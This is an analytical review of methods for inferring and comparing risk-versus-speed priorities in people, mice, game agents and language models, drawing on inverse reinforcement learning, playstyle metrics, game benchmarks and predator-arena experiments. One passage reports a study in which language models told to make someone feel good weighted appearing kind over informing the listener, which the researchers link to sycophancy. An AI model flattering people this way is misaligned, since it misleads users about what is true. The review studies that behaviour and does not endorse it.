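Most algorithms for inferring priorities from choices assume that the chooser acts optimally apart from random noise. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) cites evidence that people depart from this assumption systematically. The standard algorithms assume a constant discount factor, while people tend to discount steeply over short delays and more gently over long ones. The algorithms also assume that the chooser is indifferent to risk itself, but people often care about it.

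*Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) reviews mathematical results showing that a wrong model of the chooser usually yields a wrong reward. With continuous controls, such as a steering wheel, even a tiny error in the model can produce an almost arbitrarily large error in the reward. The output doesn't reveal these errors. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that the fitted reward is still well defined when the model is wrong, but it may not be the chooser's own.

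Foresight is a good example. A player who looks only 30 steps ahead can see that the fast route reaches the flag in 20 steps, but the safe route takes 40, so to her it seems to lead nowhere. If there is no penalty for dying, she will attempt almost any jump, however risky. An observer who assumes that she plans the whole level will conclude that she hardly minds dying, even though she would climb the ledges on the safe route if she could see that they led to the flag.

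Kim and colleagues tested whether assumptions about planning depth matter with real people. On road crossings it had not been trained on, their method, which lets planning depth vary with the situation, predicted 64.7% of participants' actions, against 54.9% for a standard method that assumes unlimited foresight. On the highway, the figures were 71.8% and 62.9%. The inferred rewards differed much less between the two methods, with correlations of about 0.75 and 0.86, not far from those between repeated runs of the same method. This agreement is mildly reassuring, but both methods could still be wrong, and nobody knows the participants' true rewards.

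The study also shows why people's priorities can't be read directly from a fitted reward. The reward favoured stepping forward over waiting in all ten combinations of road position and traffic that Kim and colleagues examined, yet in six of them participants waited more often than they stepped forward. The danger of stepping out lies in what happens next, so the model captures it in planning rather than in the reward for the step. Behaviour cloning, which infers no reward, predicted individual actions better than either method.

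Priorities are also hard to infer from a chooser who is still learning. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) consider a learner whose average shortfall from the best possible score shrinks to zero. They prove that an observer can work out which action is best for such a learner, but cannot in general recover the sizes of the rewards, which are needed to calculate an exchange rate. If the learner instead settles into the noisy choice rule above, the sizes can be recovered. Choices made in a beginner's first hour with a game, or by an agent halfway through training, are therefore poor evidence of priorities.

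*Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) shows that good decisions can look like mistakes when a dataset omits something the decision-maker could see. A game log that leaves out the number of remaining lives would have this effect.

### How skill can look like a priority

Skill is the most serious problem for comparing people with game agents. The D in the choice model should be the extra risk that this particular player runs. If a trapdoor opens at random, the game's code fixes that risk, but at a pit of spikes the risk depends on the player's timing.

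Consider an expert whose jump adds only 1 point of risk and who would accept at most 2 points to save 20 steps. She jumps. So does a beginner whose jump adds 11 points and who would accept 18. Their choices are identical, but the expert values a point of risk at 10 steps and the beginner at 1.1. Now take two players who would both accept up to 5 points. An expert, facing 1 point, jumps, while a beginner, facing 29, climbs the ledges. They choose differently and have the same priority. (These numbers are invented too.)

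The error biases the fitted exchange rate predictably. Suppose a researcher uses the average player's extra risk at each pit for everyone, but an expert's real extra risk is always a tenth of that. The expert's fitted b will then be a tenth of its true value, so an expert who values a point at 10 steps will appear to value it at 1. An agent with exactly human priorities will therefore look reckless if its timing is better than a person's, and timid if its timing is worse.

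Measuring each player's actual failure rate removes only part of the error, because people choose according to the risk they think they face. Someone who falls on one jump in five but believes it is one in twenty will look bold when she is only overconfident. She may also not have noticed the danger. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues, 2025) uses a small driving game in which reaching the goal earns 100, hitting a parked car loses 100, and a car on ice slides sideways 40% of the time. The best policy avoids the ice, but a simulated driver that strongly tends to overlook ice drives straight over it and risks hitting the parked cars, even though it has the same rewards as a driver who notices the ice. The paper shows that standard inverse reinforcement learning is not guaranteed to recover the behaviour of a driver with limited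 attention.

An agent's counterpart to belief is its network's learned estimate of future reward. If the agent rarely practised a jump, or practised on narrower pits, that estimate can be badly wrong. We can't tell from behaviour alone whether a choice reflects the agent's priorities or a bad estimate, since *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) treats an agent's model of the world as only partly inferable from its behaviour.

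### Separating skill, belief and priority

The way out is to measure the three separately, which for a human player takes three tasks.

- For skill, she attempts each jump many times with no other route available, and the researcher counts the failures.
- For belief, she chooses between two bets with the same prize. One pays if she clears the pit, the other if a random draw with stated odds comes up. The odds at which she switches show how likely she thinks she is to succeed.
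- For priority, a gate replaces the pit and kills at random with odds displayed on the screen. Timing no longer matters, so everyone faces the same risk. The researcher varies the odds and the steps saved, and fits the choice model.

The player's exchange rate, inferred from her choices at the gates, and her estimate of the risk, inferred from her bets, should together predict how often she jumps at the real pits. If she jumps more often than predicted, she may enjoy jumping for its own sake.

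Some earlier studies measured the chooser before inferring priorities. Schwarzer and colleagues describe studies that used tasks with known rewards to infer people's beliefs about how a system responds to them, and one that estimated drivers' expertise by assuming that hitting obstacles is undesirable. Tasks with known rewards still require a normative assumption, that people want what the experimenter pays them for. Schwarzer and colleagues' own method trains a network to infer rewards directly from behaviour, using examples where the reward is known. It works well on simulated robot tasks even when the demonstrations are poor, but new behaviour has to come from the same kind of chooser as the examples, so a network trained on people could not be relied on to infer an agent's rewards.

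Estimating a failure rate by counting failures takes many attempts. If a player's true failure rate is 2%, a hundred attempts measure it with a standard error of 1.4 points, which is nearly as large as the 2 points that the more cautious chooser above would accept. An agent can make ten thousand attempts, which cuts the error to 0.14 points. The gates are harder to use with an agent, because it can't interpret odds on a screen unless it has encountered them in training, and that extra training may change how it trades time against risk.

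### Reading trade-offs in language models

Choices between remarks can reveal priorities in much the same way as choices between routes. Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, borrowed a model that psychologists had developed for polite speech in people. In a typical story someone has baked a cake, the speaker privately gives it one star out of five, and the language model picks what the speaker would say from eight options, such as "not amazing". The cognitive model scores each remark as

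value = w₁ × informativeness + w₂ × kindness + w₃ × self-presentation

where self-presentation is how well the remark conveys the mix of honesty and kindness that the speaker wants to be seen to have. The choice then follows the same formula as before, and the researchers fit the weights to the answers. They also asked each language model separately whether each remark would be true of a cake with a given rating. This is a version of the belief task, since it keeps an odd understanding of "not amazing" from passing for unkindness.

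Language models with a reasoning budget leaned more towards appearing informative than those without one, by 0.21 to 0.23 on a scale from 0 (all kindness) to 1 (all information). When Murthy and colleagues told the models to make someone feel good, the models gave a lot of weight to appearing kind and little to informing the listener or actually being kind, as the researchers had predicted for sycophancy. The researchers also tracked smaller open models through preference training. The weights on these goals shifted most in the first quarter of training, and the choice of starting model seemed to matter more than the feedback data or the training algorithm.

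The method is best at showing which trade-off shifts when something about a model changes. The cause of the shift can still be unclear, because some of the reasoning comparisons are between different models, such as ChatGPT-4o and o4-mini. Comparisons with people are less exact, because the human scores come from an earlier experiment with a different rating scale. People scored 0.49 when told to be informative and 0.37 when told to be kind, while the language models' scores changed much more under similar instructions. The size of that change is more informative than the exact scores.

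Murthy and colleagues acknowledge that the three goals, which psychologists chose to explain people, may not best describe language models. If a language model picked remarks based on something else, such as how common they are in online reviews, the fitting would still assign a weight to each of the three goals.

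## Comparing records of human and agent play

Comparing records of play takes fewer assumptions than inferring an exchange rate, which requires a researcher to assume something about how the chooser decides. Many games log what players do, so a researcher can measure how much a person's log differs from an agent's. The hard part is choosing a measure, because two records can agree closely on one and hardly at all on another.

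### Single moves

The most fine-grained method compares individual decisions. Researchers give the program positions from recorded human games and count how often it chooses the same action as the human player. McIlroy-Young and colleagues used this test on Maia, their family of chess programs trained on human games, with positions from the website Lichess.

Rautureau and Piette (2025), in *CogniPlay*, point out that the Maia results don't include an estimate of the highest match rate a program could reach. Players of similar strength often choose different moves in the same position, so no program could match them all. Rautureau and Piette suggest estimating this maximum from how consistent the human records are with one another. They also doubt that a high match rate alone is enough to call a program human-like, since a model trained to predict recorded moves may do well on the test and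 still generalise badly.

The match rate can be higher for the less human-like of two programs. Suppose that in some position 60% of players capture a pawn, 30% retreat and 10% castle. A program that always captures will match 60% of the recorded moves, the highest possible rate. A program that varies its choice in exactly the human proportions will match only 46% (0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1²), even though its choices over many games would be indistinguishable from the players'.

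The match rate also counts every decision equally, which is a problem when comparing priorities. A run through the platform level might take 1,000 button presses, and perhaps ten of them determine whether the figure jumps a pit or climbs the ledges. An agent that disagrees with people on all ten and agrees everywhere else has a match rate of 99%. To compare attitudes to risk, researchers would have to pick out those ten decisions and score them separately.

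### Places visited and playstyle distance

A slightly coarser method compares where players went rather than which buttons they pressed. *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning* (Tsividis, Loula and colleagues, 2021) compared 300 people with several programs on 90 simple video games and included heat maps of the time each player spent on each square of the board. People took short, direct paths to particular objects. DDQN, a reward-trained agent that learns to estimate the return from each action, wandered more and often stayed in a small part of the board for long stretches.

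One way to compare two such maps is to take the smaller of the two shares of time at each place and add these up to get the overlap. If a person spends 70% of the level on the ground and 30% on the ledges, and an agent spends 90% and 10%, the overlap is 70% + 10%, or 80%. A later section describes a comparison of this kind between mice and agents. The overlap leaves out the order of events and the circumstances, so a player who climbs the ledges to avoid the spikes and one who climbs them to fetch a coin can produce the same map. Much of the overlap may also come from the level itself, since everyone has to cross the same ground to reach the flag.

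*Playstyle distance* takes into account the situations in which players act. Lin proposes a general measure of playstyle based on discrete states, and applies measures of this family to racing games, Atari games, 2048 and Go. The general idea is to sort a game's situations into a limited number of groups and compare what the players do within each group. One group might hold every moment when the character stands at the edge of a pit on its last life. If a person jumps in 30% of those moments and an agent in 80%, they differ by 50 percentage points in that group. Averaging such differences over all the groups gives a distance between the two players.

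Comparing what players do in similar situations comes closer to comparing their priorities, because two players don't look different just for ending up in different places. But the method needs situations that both players encountered, and a very cautious person and a very bold agent may share few of them. The way situations are grouped also determines which differences are visible. If wide and narrow pits are grouped together, a player who jumps only the narrow ones will look the same as a player who jumps at random half the time.

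### Task-sets in Bleeding Edge

*Toward Human-AI Alignment in Large-Scale Multi-Player Games* compares players at the level of tasks, such as attacking or running away. The researchers had about 100,000 recorded games of Bleeding Edge, in which two teams of four fight over power cells. The teams first collect the cells from around the map, then carry them to platforms to score.

The unit of analysis is the *task-set*, which consists of an affordance condition and a completion condition. The first specifies when a player is in a position to do the task, and the second specifies when the player has done it. For example, the fight and flight task-sets share an affordance condition, which holds when the nearest enemy is within 2,100 distance units and has more than half its health, and the player's character is moving towards it. The player completes the fight task by dealing damage, and the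 flight task by moving away while the enemy is within 3,500 units.

The researchers kept only the moments at which both tasks were open to the player. For each number of steps x after such a moment t, they calculated

P(completion at t + x | both afforded at t) = completions x steps after both were afforded / time steps at which both were afforded

Suppose both tasks are open at 1,000 time steps, and 20 steps later the player is fleeing in 300 of those cases and dealing damage in 100. The probabilities at x = 20 are then 0.3 for fleeing and 0.1 for dealing damage. Repeating the calculation for every x gives one curve for each task.

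Three numbers summarise each curve: its area, the height of its peak and the step at which it peaks. For each pair of tasks, the fight and flight curves give six numbers and the ratios between them give three more, which makes 36 numbers for the four pairs. A standard algorithm called UMAP then uses each player's 36 numbers to place the player on a flat map, where players with similar curves are close together.

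The fight-flight map of human players covered 123 people who had each played at least three games as the character Daemon, 637 games in all. Everyone fled more than they fought, but the ratio of fighting to fleeing varied, and a player's position on the map followed this ratio rather than their score. The general preference for flight may partly reflect how fight and flight were defined, since backing away is easier than landing a blow, so the differences between players are more informative than the overall preference.

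The second axis, explore-exploit, uses three pairs of tasks, such as moving toward or away from the nearest cluster of power cells. People mostly moved toward the cells, though again some did so more than others. The third axis separates solo play from team play. It applies when no teammate is within 3,500 units, and a player who then comes within 2,100 units of one counts as having regrouped.

The AI players were much more alike. Of the 116 that played Daemon, almost all fled, and they rarely completed a fight task. They were about equally likely to explore and to exploit. They also spent far more of their time alone than people did with the same characters:

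| Character | People, time alone | AI players, time alone |
|---|---|---|
| Daemon (damage) | 44% | 74% |
| ZeroCool (support) | 31% | 70% |
| Makutu (tank) | 35% | 70% |

The researchers take these differences as evidence that the agents are not aligned with humans. However, they trained the agent by behaviour cloning on about 7,900 hours of human play, not by reward. We can therefore use the study's method for comparing players, but we can't infer from its findings how reward training affects priorities.

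The uniformity is doubtful even as a finding about cloned agents. The 116 AI players were one-minute runs of a single network, while each point on the human map was a different person averaged over at least three games. One-minute samples of a single person's play might look fairly uniform too. The other seven characters in the AI runs also did not react, and each kept repeating the last action its human player had taken in the original recording, such as walking forward. Regrouping with such teammates is hard, which may explain some of the solo play.

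The method improves the study of priorities because it compares choices only where both options were open. A researcher could define jumping and climbing as a pair of tasks, both available at the edge of every pit. The results would still depend on the character as well as the player. Of 23 people who had played at least three games with both Daemon and ZeroCool, 11 switched between a fighting and a fleeing style when they changed character. A person's place on the fight-flight axis therefore depends partly on what the character is good at.

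### How long players take to learn

The coarsest measures are based only on how long a player takes to succeed, not on individual moves. Tsividis and colleagues used games written in a simple description language that specifies the objects, what happens when they touch, and how the player wins or loses. Every object appears as a plain coloured block, so the player has to find out which is the key and which is the monster.

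For comparison with people they built EMPA, short for Exploring, Modeling, and Planning Agent. EMPA starts with a language of possible rules and works out which rules best explain what it has seen. It deliberately brings together kinds of objects that it has not yet seen touch, and it plans by simulating the game under its current theory. Tsividis and colleagues scored every player with

learning efficiency = (levels completed / levels in the game) × (levels completed / steps taken)

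A player who completes four of five levels in 800 steps gets 0.8 × 0.005, or 0.004. EMPA came within a factor of ten of human efficiency on 79 of the 90 games, while DDQN was more than 100 times less efficient than people on 67. The researchers say DDQN's result is unsurprising because it begins by acting randomly and has none of the background knowledge people bring to a new game.

The researchers also counted contacts with objects that kill the player instantly. People and EMPA typically touched them a handful of times in total, while DDQN touched them hundreds or thousands of times before learning to avoid them. For most of that time DDQN had not learned which objects were deadly, so its training record is poor evidence of how much weight it gave to survival, as it would be for anyone still learning.

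*Reason to Play*, published in May 2026, compares how 32 people and several kinds of program learned games of the same type. Each person played six nine-level games in a brain scanner, with 60 seconds for each level. The participants were in two groups, and five of the six games were the same for both, so there were seven different games. The paper refers to twelve because it counts each group's games separately.

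The programs included EMPA, DDQN and EfficientZero, a reward-trained agent that learns its own model of the game and plans with it. The researchers also tested eight large reasoning models, five from the Qwen 3.5 family and three from DeepSeek. These models received each board as text, with objects named by colour, and had to work out the rules during play without changing their weights. At each step they could reread their earlier reasoning.

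The main measure, discovery, is the number of steps a player takes to win a level for the first time. The researchers pooled the levels to get one distribution of discovery times for people and another for each program. They compared the distributions using the *earth mover's distance*, the average amount by which values in one distribution must shift to turn it into the other. They calculated it on a logarithmic scale, so it reflects ratios. If the logarithm is natural, as the reported medians suggest, a distance of 3.07 means a typical shift by a factor of about 21, and 0.28 means a factor of about 1.3.

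| Player | Discovery distance from people | Median steps for later wins on the same level |
|---|---|---|
| People | – | 32 |
| Reasoning models | 0.28 to 0.65 | 45 to 88 |
| EMPA | 0.49 | 34 |
| DDQN | 3.07 | 189 |
| EfficientZero | 3.22 | 40 |

The closest model was DeepSeek V4-Pro, at 0.28. The gap between reasoning models and reward-trained game agents is large, but part of it comes from what the researchers count as experience. EfficientZero's figure includes the steps it took on three easy practice levels before each game. The figures for the reasoning models leave out the enormous amount of text they were trained on, and the figures for people leave out the games they had played before. *Reason to Play* acknowledges that it cannot control for the models' prior knowledge.

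Discovery times also cover only the levels that a player eventually won, so a model that fails the hard levels and wins the easy ones at human speed will get a good discovery distance. People solved 75% of levels. The three most successful reasoning models solved between 55% and 65%, and V4-Pro was not among them. An appendix table that averages the games gives much higher rates for the models, including 85% for V4-Pro, and the paper doesn't reconcile the two sets of figures. People also moved on after a minute whether or not they had won, while programs had to win twice in a row. The researchers trimmed the human records to fit the programs' rule.

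The study measures how people learn rather than what they prioritise, but its games contain trade-offs. In Lemmings, for example, the player digs tunnels to guide small creatures to safety, and each use of the shovel lowers the score slightly. The researchers have released the replays, so someone could count how often people and programs dig despite the penalty.

### Repeating what worked

The second column of the table gives a different ranking from the first. After their first win on a level, people, EMPA and EfficientZero won again in 32 to 40 steps, while the reasoning models needed 45 to 88. These models may have needed more steps because they often replayed the whole winning route, including its detours, even when their written reasoning had described a shorter one. One model went to the door, then to the key, then back to the door, when it could have gone to the key first.

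Sticking to a proven route could look like a priority, since someone who values a certain win over saving a few steps would do the same. It could equally be a habit of copying whatever is already in the conversation. The behavior faded as the Qwen models got larger and was almost absent in the DeepSeek models, including V4-Pro, so reasoning models probably don't have a general preference for safe routes.

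*Learn2Play Bench* (October 2026) reports a similar contrast in 20 text games with unfamiliar rules. In one, stealing a colleague's lunch helps the player get promoted and hard work does not. The paper compares the three best human players of each game with the agents. When the game stayed the same between attempts, successive action sequences had an average similarity of 0.54 for the human players and 0.66 for the agents. After an attempt that went worse than the one before, the human players set a new personal best on the next attempt 33% of the time, compared with 22% for the agents.

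The best human player's highest score averaged 84.3 across the games, slightly above the 81.8 of the best agent, Claude Opus 5 running in the coding program Claude Code. Averaged over all attempts, however, that agent scored 62.3 and the best human players 53.5. This pattern would be expected if people gave up reliable points to try something new.

The design of the study may have produced much of this apparent difference in priorities. Extra pay for the highest scores gave players a reason to risk bad attempts for a chance at a record, and selecting the top scorers favours people whose experiments happened to succeed. Players paid by average score might have repeated themselves as much as the agents did.

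### Scores relative to people in ARC-AGI-3

Some benchmarks measure a system's skill relative to human players, and their scores are easy to misread as measures of human-like play. ARC-AGI-3, from the ARC Prize Foundation, consists of unfamiliar games whose rules the player has to discover. It scores a system by the levels it completes and how many actions it needs compared with people who are new to the game. The score therefore measures skill at learning, as does the efficiency formula of Tsividis and colleagues.

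Scores have risen quickly, from about 0.5% for the best frontier model when the benchmark came out in March 2026 to 30.16% for Claude Opus 5 in July. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, September 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the game. The same model scored 99.9% on a second harness with features OpenAI designed to manage the model's context. The foundation treats 62.7% as the score to compare with those of other models.

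A score near 100% means a system completes the games in about as few actions as the human baseline, but it could use those actions quite differently. For example, two players may both finish in 200 actions, even though one finds out which objects are dangerous by running into them and starting again, and the other by watching from a distance.

The choice of harness also matters when comparing behaviour. In *Learn2Play Bench*, Claude Opus 5's average highest score was 74.5 in one harness and 81.8 in another. A habit that appears in a record of a language model's play, such as repeating old routes, may therefore come from the model or its harness.

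### Attention and brain activity

Two players can press the same button for different reasons, so some researchers have looked for evidence of what players take into account. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Machine versus Human Attention in Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, compared human and agent attention in six Atari games. They trained agents with PPO, a common algorithm, then blurred one small patch of the screen at a time and measured how much the network's internal state changed. They used a model trained on expert players' eye movements to predict where a person would look on the same screen.

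The correlation between human and agent attention maps rose from 0.17 before training to 0.32 after it. The researchers also trained agents with discount factors (γ) from 0.1 to 0.9999, and the agents' maps were most similar to the human maps at a γ of 0.9. In Breakout, the agent with a γ of 0.9 attended mainly to the ball, while one with a γ of 0.9999 attended to the number of lives left. In Seaquest, a submarine game, agents with a γ of 0.99 or more attended to the oxygen gauge while an enemy approached from the left.

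People plan further ahead than a discount factor of 0.9 per step implies. The games run at 60 frames a second, and Guo and colleagues describe their version as having no frame skipping, so a reward one second away would keep only 0.2% of its value. The researchers' explanation is that people remember slow-changing information, such as the number of lives, and look at it only occasionally, so eye movements don't reflect it. This is an early study of one family of agents, but the same caution applies to any use of gaze as evidence of what someone cares about.

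*Reason to Play* compares the programs with people's brain activity, which a scanner measured indirectly through changes in blood oxygen. The researchers showed each model the same boards that a person had seen and recorded the activity inside the network before it produced any output. They then fitted a regression to predict the scanner signal from that activity, with separate terms for button presses, the game and level, and the passage of time. They tested the predictions on levels left out of the fitting, using data from 21 of the 32 participants.

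In visual areas of the brain, predictions from the strongest reasoning models correlated with the measured signal at about 0.07 to 0.10, while the best reward-trained agent stayed below 0.015. These correlations are small, but they are in the range of earlier studies of people listening to stories. The reasoning models had the advantage in all six groups of brain regions.

Several controls narrow down what the result means. Trained models did 6.4 to 6.9 times better than untrained networks with the same architecture, so the training matters. Shuffling the order of the network's activity within an episode, a level or a game made the predictions much worse, so the match follows the play from moment to moment. But adding hints about the rules or cutting the history of play to a tenth of its length made little difference. The researchers conclude that the match reflects how the models represent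 the current board rather than how they plan or learn.

Qwen3.5-35B-A3B best predicted brain activity, whereas V4-Pro was closest to humans in behaviour, so a model that resembles people in one respect may not in the other. The brain result is even less direct evidence of shared priorities than the behavioural one, because two players can represent a pit of spikes in much the same way and disagree about whether to jump over it.

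### Reaction times and other physical differences

People's eyes and hands take time to respond, a delay that agents usually don't have. In *Human-level performance in 3D multiplayer games with population-based reinforcement learning*, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2019) trained agents to play Capture the Flag, a team game in which players can tag opponents. The agents first tried to tag an opponent 258 milliseconds after it came into view, while people took 559 milliseconds.

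A gap in reaction time like this can easily look like a difference in how much danger a player accepts. Suppose an enemy charges at 10 metres per second. It covers 5.6 metres before a person reacts and 2.6 metres before an agent does, so the person has to keep more than twice the distance to be equally safe. An equally cautious agent will therefore stand closer to its enemies and appear bolder on a heat map or a fight-flight axis. This is a physical version of the skill problem described in the previous section.

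The difference can also give one side options that the other lacks. Tsividis and colleagues noticed that EMPA, which can move faster than most people, found solutions that require quick coordination and that people often did not attempt. Their games ran continuously for people but paused until the programs acted. When a person doesn't take such a route, it is unclear from the record whether she thought it too risky or couldn't press the keys fast enough.

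Researchers can slow the agent down or give the person more time. Guo and colleagues used recordings in which the game advanced almost frame by frame, and these players scored about 35 times higher than the human players in earlier research on Atari agents. The earlier players' scores were evidently limited mostly by speed or practice. Pausing the game makes human and agent choices easier to compare, but the recordings no longer show ordinary human play, because hardly anyone plays Seaquest one frame at a time. Adding a delay of about 300 milliseconds to the agent lets people play the game normally, but the agent has to be trained with the delay so that it can learn how much distance a slower player needs.

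## Experiments that set survival against speed or success

In ordinary play, players rarely have to give up time or reward to stay safe, and a researcher who works from recordings can't control how much they must give up. In an experiment, she can put a danger between the player and the goal, set the penalty for hitting the danger and the reward for reaching the goal, and measure how much time or reward the player gives up to avoid the danger.

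### Mice and simulated agents in the same arena

One detailed comparison of this kind involves mice rather than people. In *Of Mice and Machines* (Han, Espinosa and colleagues, 2025), eight thirsty mice crossed a hexagonal arena to reach water while a robot hunted them. Obstacles blocked the view in places. The robot drove to wherever it had last seen the mouse, and when it lost sight of the mouse, it drove to a randomly chosen hidden spot. If it got within 27.5 cm, it blew a puff of air at the mouse, which counted as a capture.

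The researchers then trained an agent in a simulation of the arena. The simulated mouse and robot moved at speeds scaled to the real averages, and the agent could detect the robot only when it was in view. The agent received a reward of 1 for reaching the goal without a capture and −1 for a capture. Han and colleagues made the two equal in size because water and a puff of air are both fairly mild. Each step represented a quarter of a second, and the discount factor was 0.995. The agent used TD-MPC2, an algorithm that learns a model of its surroundings and uses it to plan a few steps ahead.

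The mice reached the water without being captured in 86% of runs and the agent reached its goal in about 80%, but they behaved differently along the way. The mice kept close to the walls in about 70% of their runs, and the agent never did. The mice often stopped near the entrance or behind obstacles, whereas the agent headed straight for the goal. Across all runs, the mice visited 77% of the arena and the agent visited 21.3%. Two other common algorithms, DQN and SAC, also produced agents that explored little and never waited.

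Lai, Espinosa and colleagues (2024) observed in *A robot-rodent interaction arena with adjustable spatial complexity* that mice used at least some of their pauses to peek around obstacles and lure the robot into positions that made escape easier.

### Making the agent behave more like a mouse

Han and colleagues made two changes to the agent's training, the first of which affected how it learned from memory. An agent of this type stores its past steps and learns from random samples of them. They multiplied the reward for bad experiences by 200 whenever the agent relearned from them. They also tried raising the share of bad experiences in each sample, and in short runs an equal mix of bad and other experiences worked best. The longer experiments relied mainly on the multiplied rewards. The agent then took more varied paths and kept closer to the walls, but it still didn't wait at the entrance.

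The second change lowered the value of situations in which the choice of action matters a lot. During training, the agent adjusts its value estimates towards a target, which became

target = reward + γ × (value of next state − α × variance of action values in that state)

The variance measures how much the estimated values of the available moves differ. It is small when no robot is nearby, because most moves lead to much the same result, and rises sharply when the robot is close, because one move leads to safety and another to capture. If half the moves in a state were worth 1 and the other half −1, the variance would be 1, and an α of 0.1 would lower the state's value by 0.1. The agent therefore learns to avoid situations where a wrong move would do serious harm, and after this change it began to wait.

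| | Mice | Original agent | Modified agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal without a capture | 86% | about 80% | not reported |
| Overlap with places the mice visited | – | 20.9% | 86.1% |
| Runs with waiting near the start | 27.7% | 0% | 32.4% |
| Average length of a run, in steps | 14.04 | 7.09 | 13.89 |

The overlap figure is weaker evidence of similarity than it looks, because it counts only whether the mice and the agent both visited a place, not how long they spent there. The mice covered 77% of the arena, so an agent that wandered everywhere would also score at least 77% by the usual measures of overlap. The modified agent still used the middle of the arena more than the mice did.

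The waiting and the run lengths are better evidence of caution, though they also need careful interpretation. The paper's plot of run lengths leaves out runs shorter than 5 steps or longer than 50, which excludes any run over 12.5 seconds. The mice's run lengths also varied more than the modified agent's, with a standard deviation of 10.4 steps against 6.2, so an agent that matches the average mouse may not reproduce the range of mouse behavior.

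Getting the agent to move like a mouse also took tuning. With a larger variance penalty it could become too cautious, and with a smaller one it sometimes took risks again. Han and colleagues say that cautious behaviour appeared only under specific settings, and they call the method a proof of concept. They chose the best-performing version of each agent for the comparison. The experiment therefore shows that tuning can make an agent move somewhat like a mouse, but not that agents with these two changes would generally do so.

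### Was the original agent reckless?

Han and colleagues conclude that reward-trained agents lack a self-preservation instinct and readily risk "death" for small gains in efficiency. "Death" is figurative here, since capture meant a puff of air for the mice and a reward of −1 for the agent. Whether the agent took too much risk depends on whose standard we apply.

If every failed run ended in capture and took as long as a successful one, the agent was too hasty even for its own reward, and training had missed a better policy. With a discount factor of 0.995, the expected return would be 0.67 at the mice's pace and success rate, compared with 0.58 at the agent's. Saving seven steps was worth only about one extra percentage point of capture risk, and the agent seems to have accepted about six.

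However, the two success rates come from different bodies in different surroundings, and a route that works for a real mouse may work less well for a simulated one. The modified agent's success rate would be a much better comparison because both agents ran in the same simulation. If the slower, modified agent avoided the robot noticeably more often, the original agent was putting itself at risk by hurrying. If it didn't, waiting gained nothing and the original agent was right to go straight for the goal. Without this figure, it is hard to tell which was the case.

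Han and colleagues suggest that evolution shaped animals through outcomes they could not undo, while standard training does not account for mortality. This reasonably explains why mice are careful, and it fits the observation that a mouse avoided the robot after one puff of air, whereas the agent needed several. But the designers also set the penalty for capture equal in size to the reward for reaching the goal, which is a simpler explanation for the agent's final behavior. Even if the agent could wait safely at the entrance for no reward, crossing would be worthwhile at any capture risk below 50%.

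Multiplying the penalty by 200 lowers this break-even risk to about 0.5%. The agent still crosses, probably because the robot roams the arena and staying put isn't safe either. The researchers describe the multiplication as imitating trauma, but it also changes the agent's reward. They also tried prioritised experience replay, which makes an agent relearn from some experiences more often without changing how good or bad they were. This sped up learning but had little effect on the agent's behaviour, which supports interpreting the multiplication as a change in reward.

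The mice kept to the walls even after they had mastered the task. Han and colleagues attribute this to innate habit, so the mice were not following the experimenters' numbers. A mouse's caution also changes with experience, which means an agent has no fixed level to match. *Economic and social modulations of innate decision-making in mice exposed to visual threats* exposed mice to a looming shadow while they went for sucrose, water or no reward, and found that rapid learning shaped their choices within the first ten trials.

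### Agents that must survive to keep earning

The mouse arena offers little reward for caution because a run lasts only a few seconds. Agents behave differently when they have to stay alive for thousands of steps. In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan (2026) trained an agent in ForageWorld, a 96-by-96 grid where it must find food and water, sleep and avoid predators. Patches of food run out and refill slowly. If the agent dies, it starts again in an arena whose layout it has never seen.

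In each new arena, the agent first looped out from its starting point and back several times, each time in a new direction. Once it had covered most of the arena, it moved mainly between food patches it had already found. It was not rewarded for exploring, but the researchers did train it to track its position as a side task, which they say made its behaviour more animal-like.

They compare these loops with those of foraging insects and rodents described in earlier research, but they didn't test any animals themselves. They also didn't measure how much danger the agent would accept for food. Still, the result makes it less likely that the straight dashes in the mouse arena reflect a general limit of reward training. Exploring an arena helps an agent over thousands of steps but makes little difference over seven.

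An agent may not learn to survive even when survival would increase its reward. In Minecraft, a game with hunger and night-time monsters, one experiment started with an agent that could already gather materials and rewarded it only for collecting more. Staying alive would have let the agent collect much more, but it never learned to eat or build a shelter and kept dying. A second agent received rewards for survival and exploration, including a penalty of 300 for dying and a reward of 100 for discovering a new type of landscape. It learned to avoid monsters, drowning and falls.

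The second agent's reward also included 0.0002 for every step it stayed alive. It would need 1.5 million steps to offset one death, so the bonus can't have mattered much compared with the penalties. An agent that dies at night restarts in daylight, so it gets little practice at the most dangerous time. To compensate, the trainers started 70% of the second agent's runs at night. An agent's apparent indifference to danger may therefore come from how training restarts the game rather than from its reward.

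### People and virtual predators

Psychologists have adapted rodent anxiety tests into games for people. *Human Hippocampus Arbitrates Approach-Avoidance Conflict* introduced one in which players collect tokens worth money while a virtual predator sleeps nearby. In *Anxiety-Like Behavioural Inhibition Is Normative under Environmental Threat-Reward Correlations*, Bach (2015) used a similar game to study whether people go for a token and how long they hesitate first.

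The player waits in a safe corner of a two-by-two grid, opposite the sleeping predator. Six tokens appear one after another on the other two squares, and each soon vanishes. To collect one, the player has to leave the corner and come back. If the predator wakes and catches her outside, she loses every token collected in that round. The predator's colour shows whether its chance of waking is 10%, 20% or 30% for each tenth of a second she spends outside.

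The 20 players in the first experiment almost always went for the first token, when they had nothing to lose. They went less often as their collection grew or the predator became more dangerous, and once they had five tokens they rarely went for the sixth. These choices roughly fit the stakes, since risking five tokens to gain one increases the expected total only if the chance of capture is below one in six. Even with the least dangerous predator, the chance exceeds that after about 0.17 seconds outside, which is very little time to go out and return.

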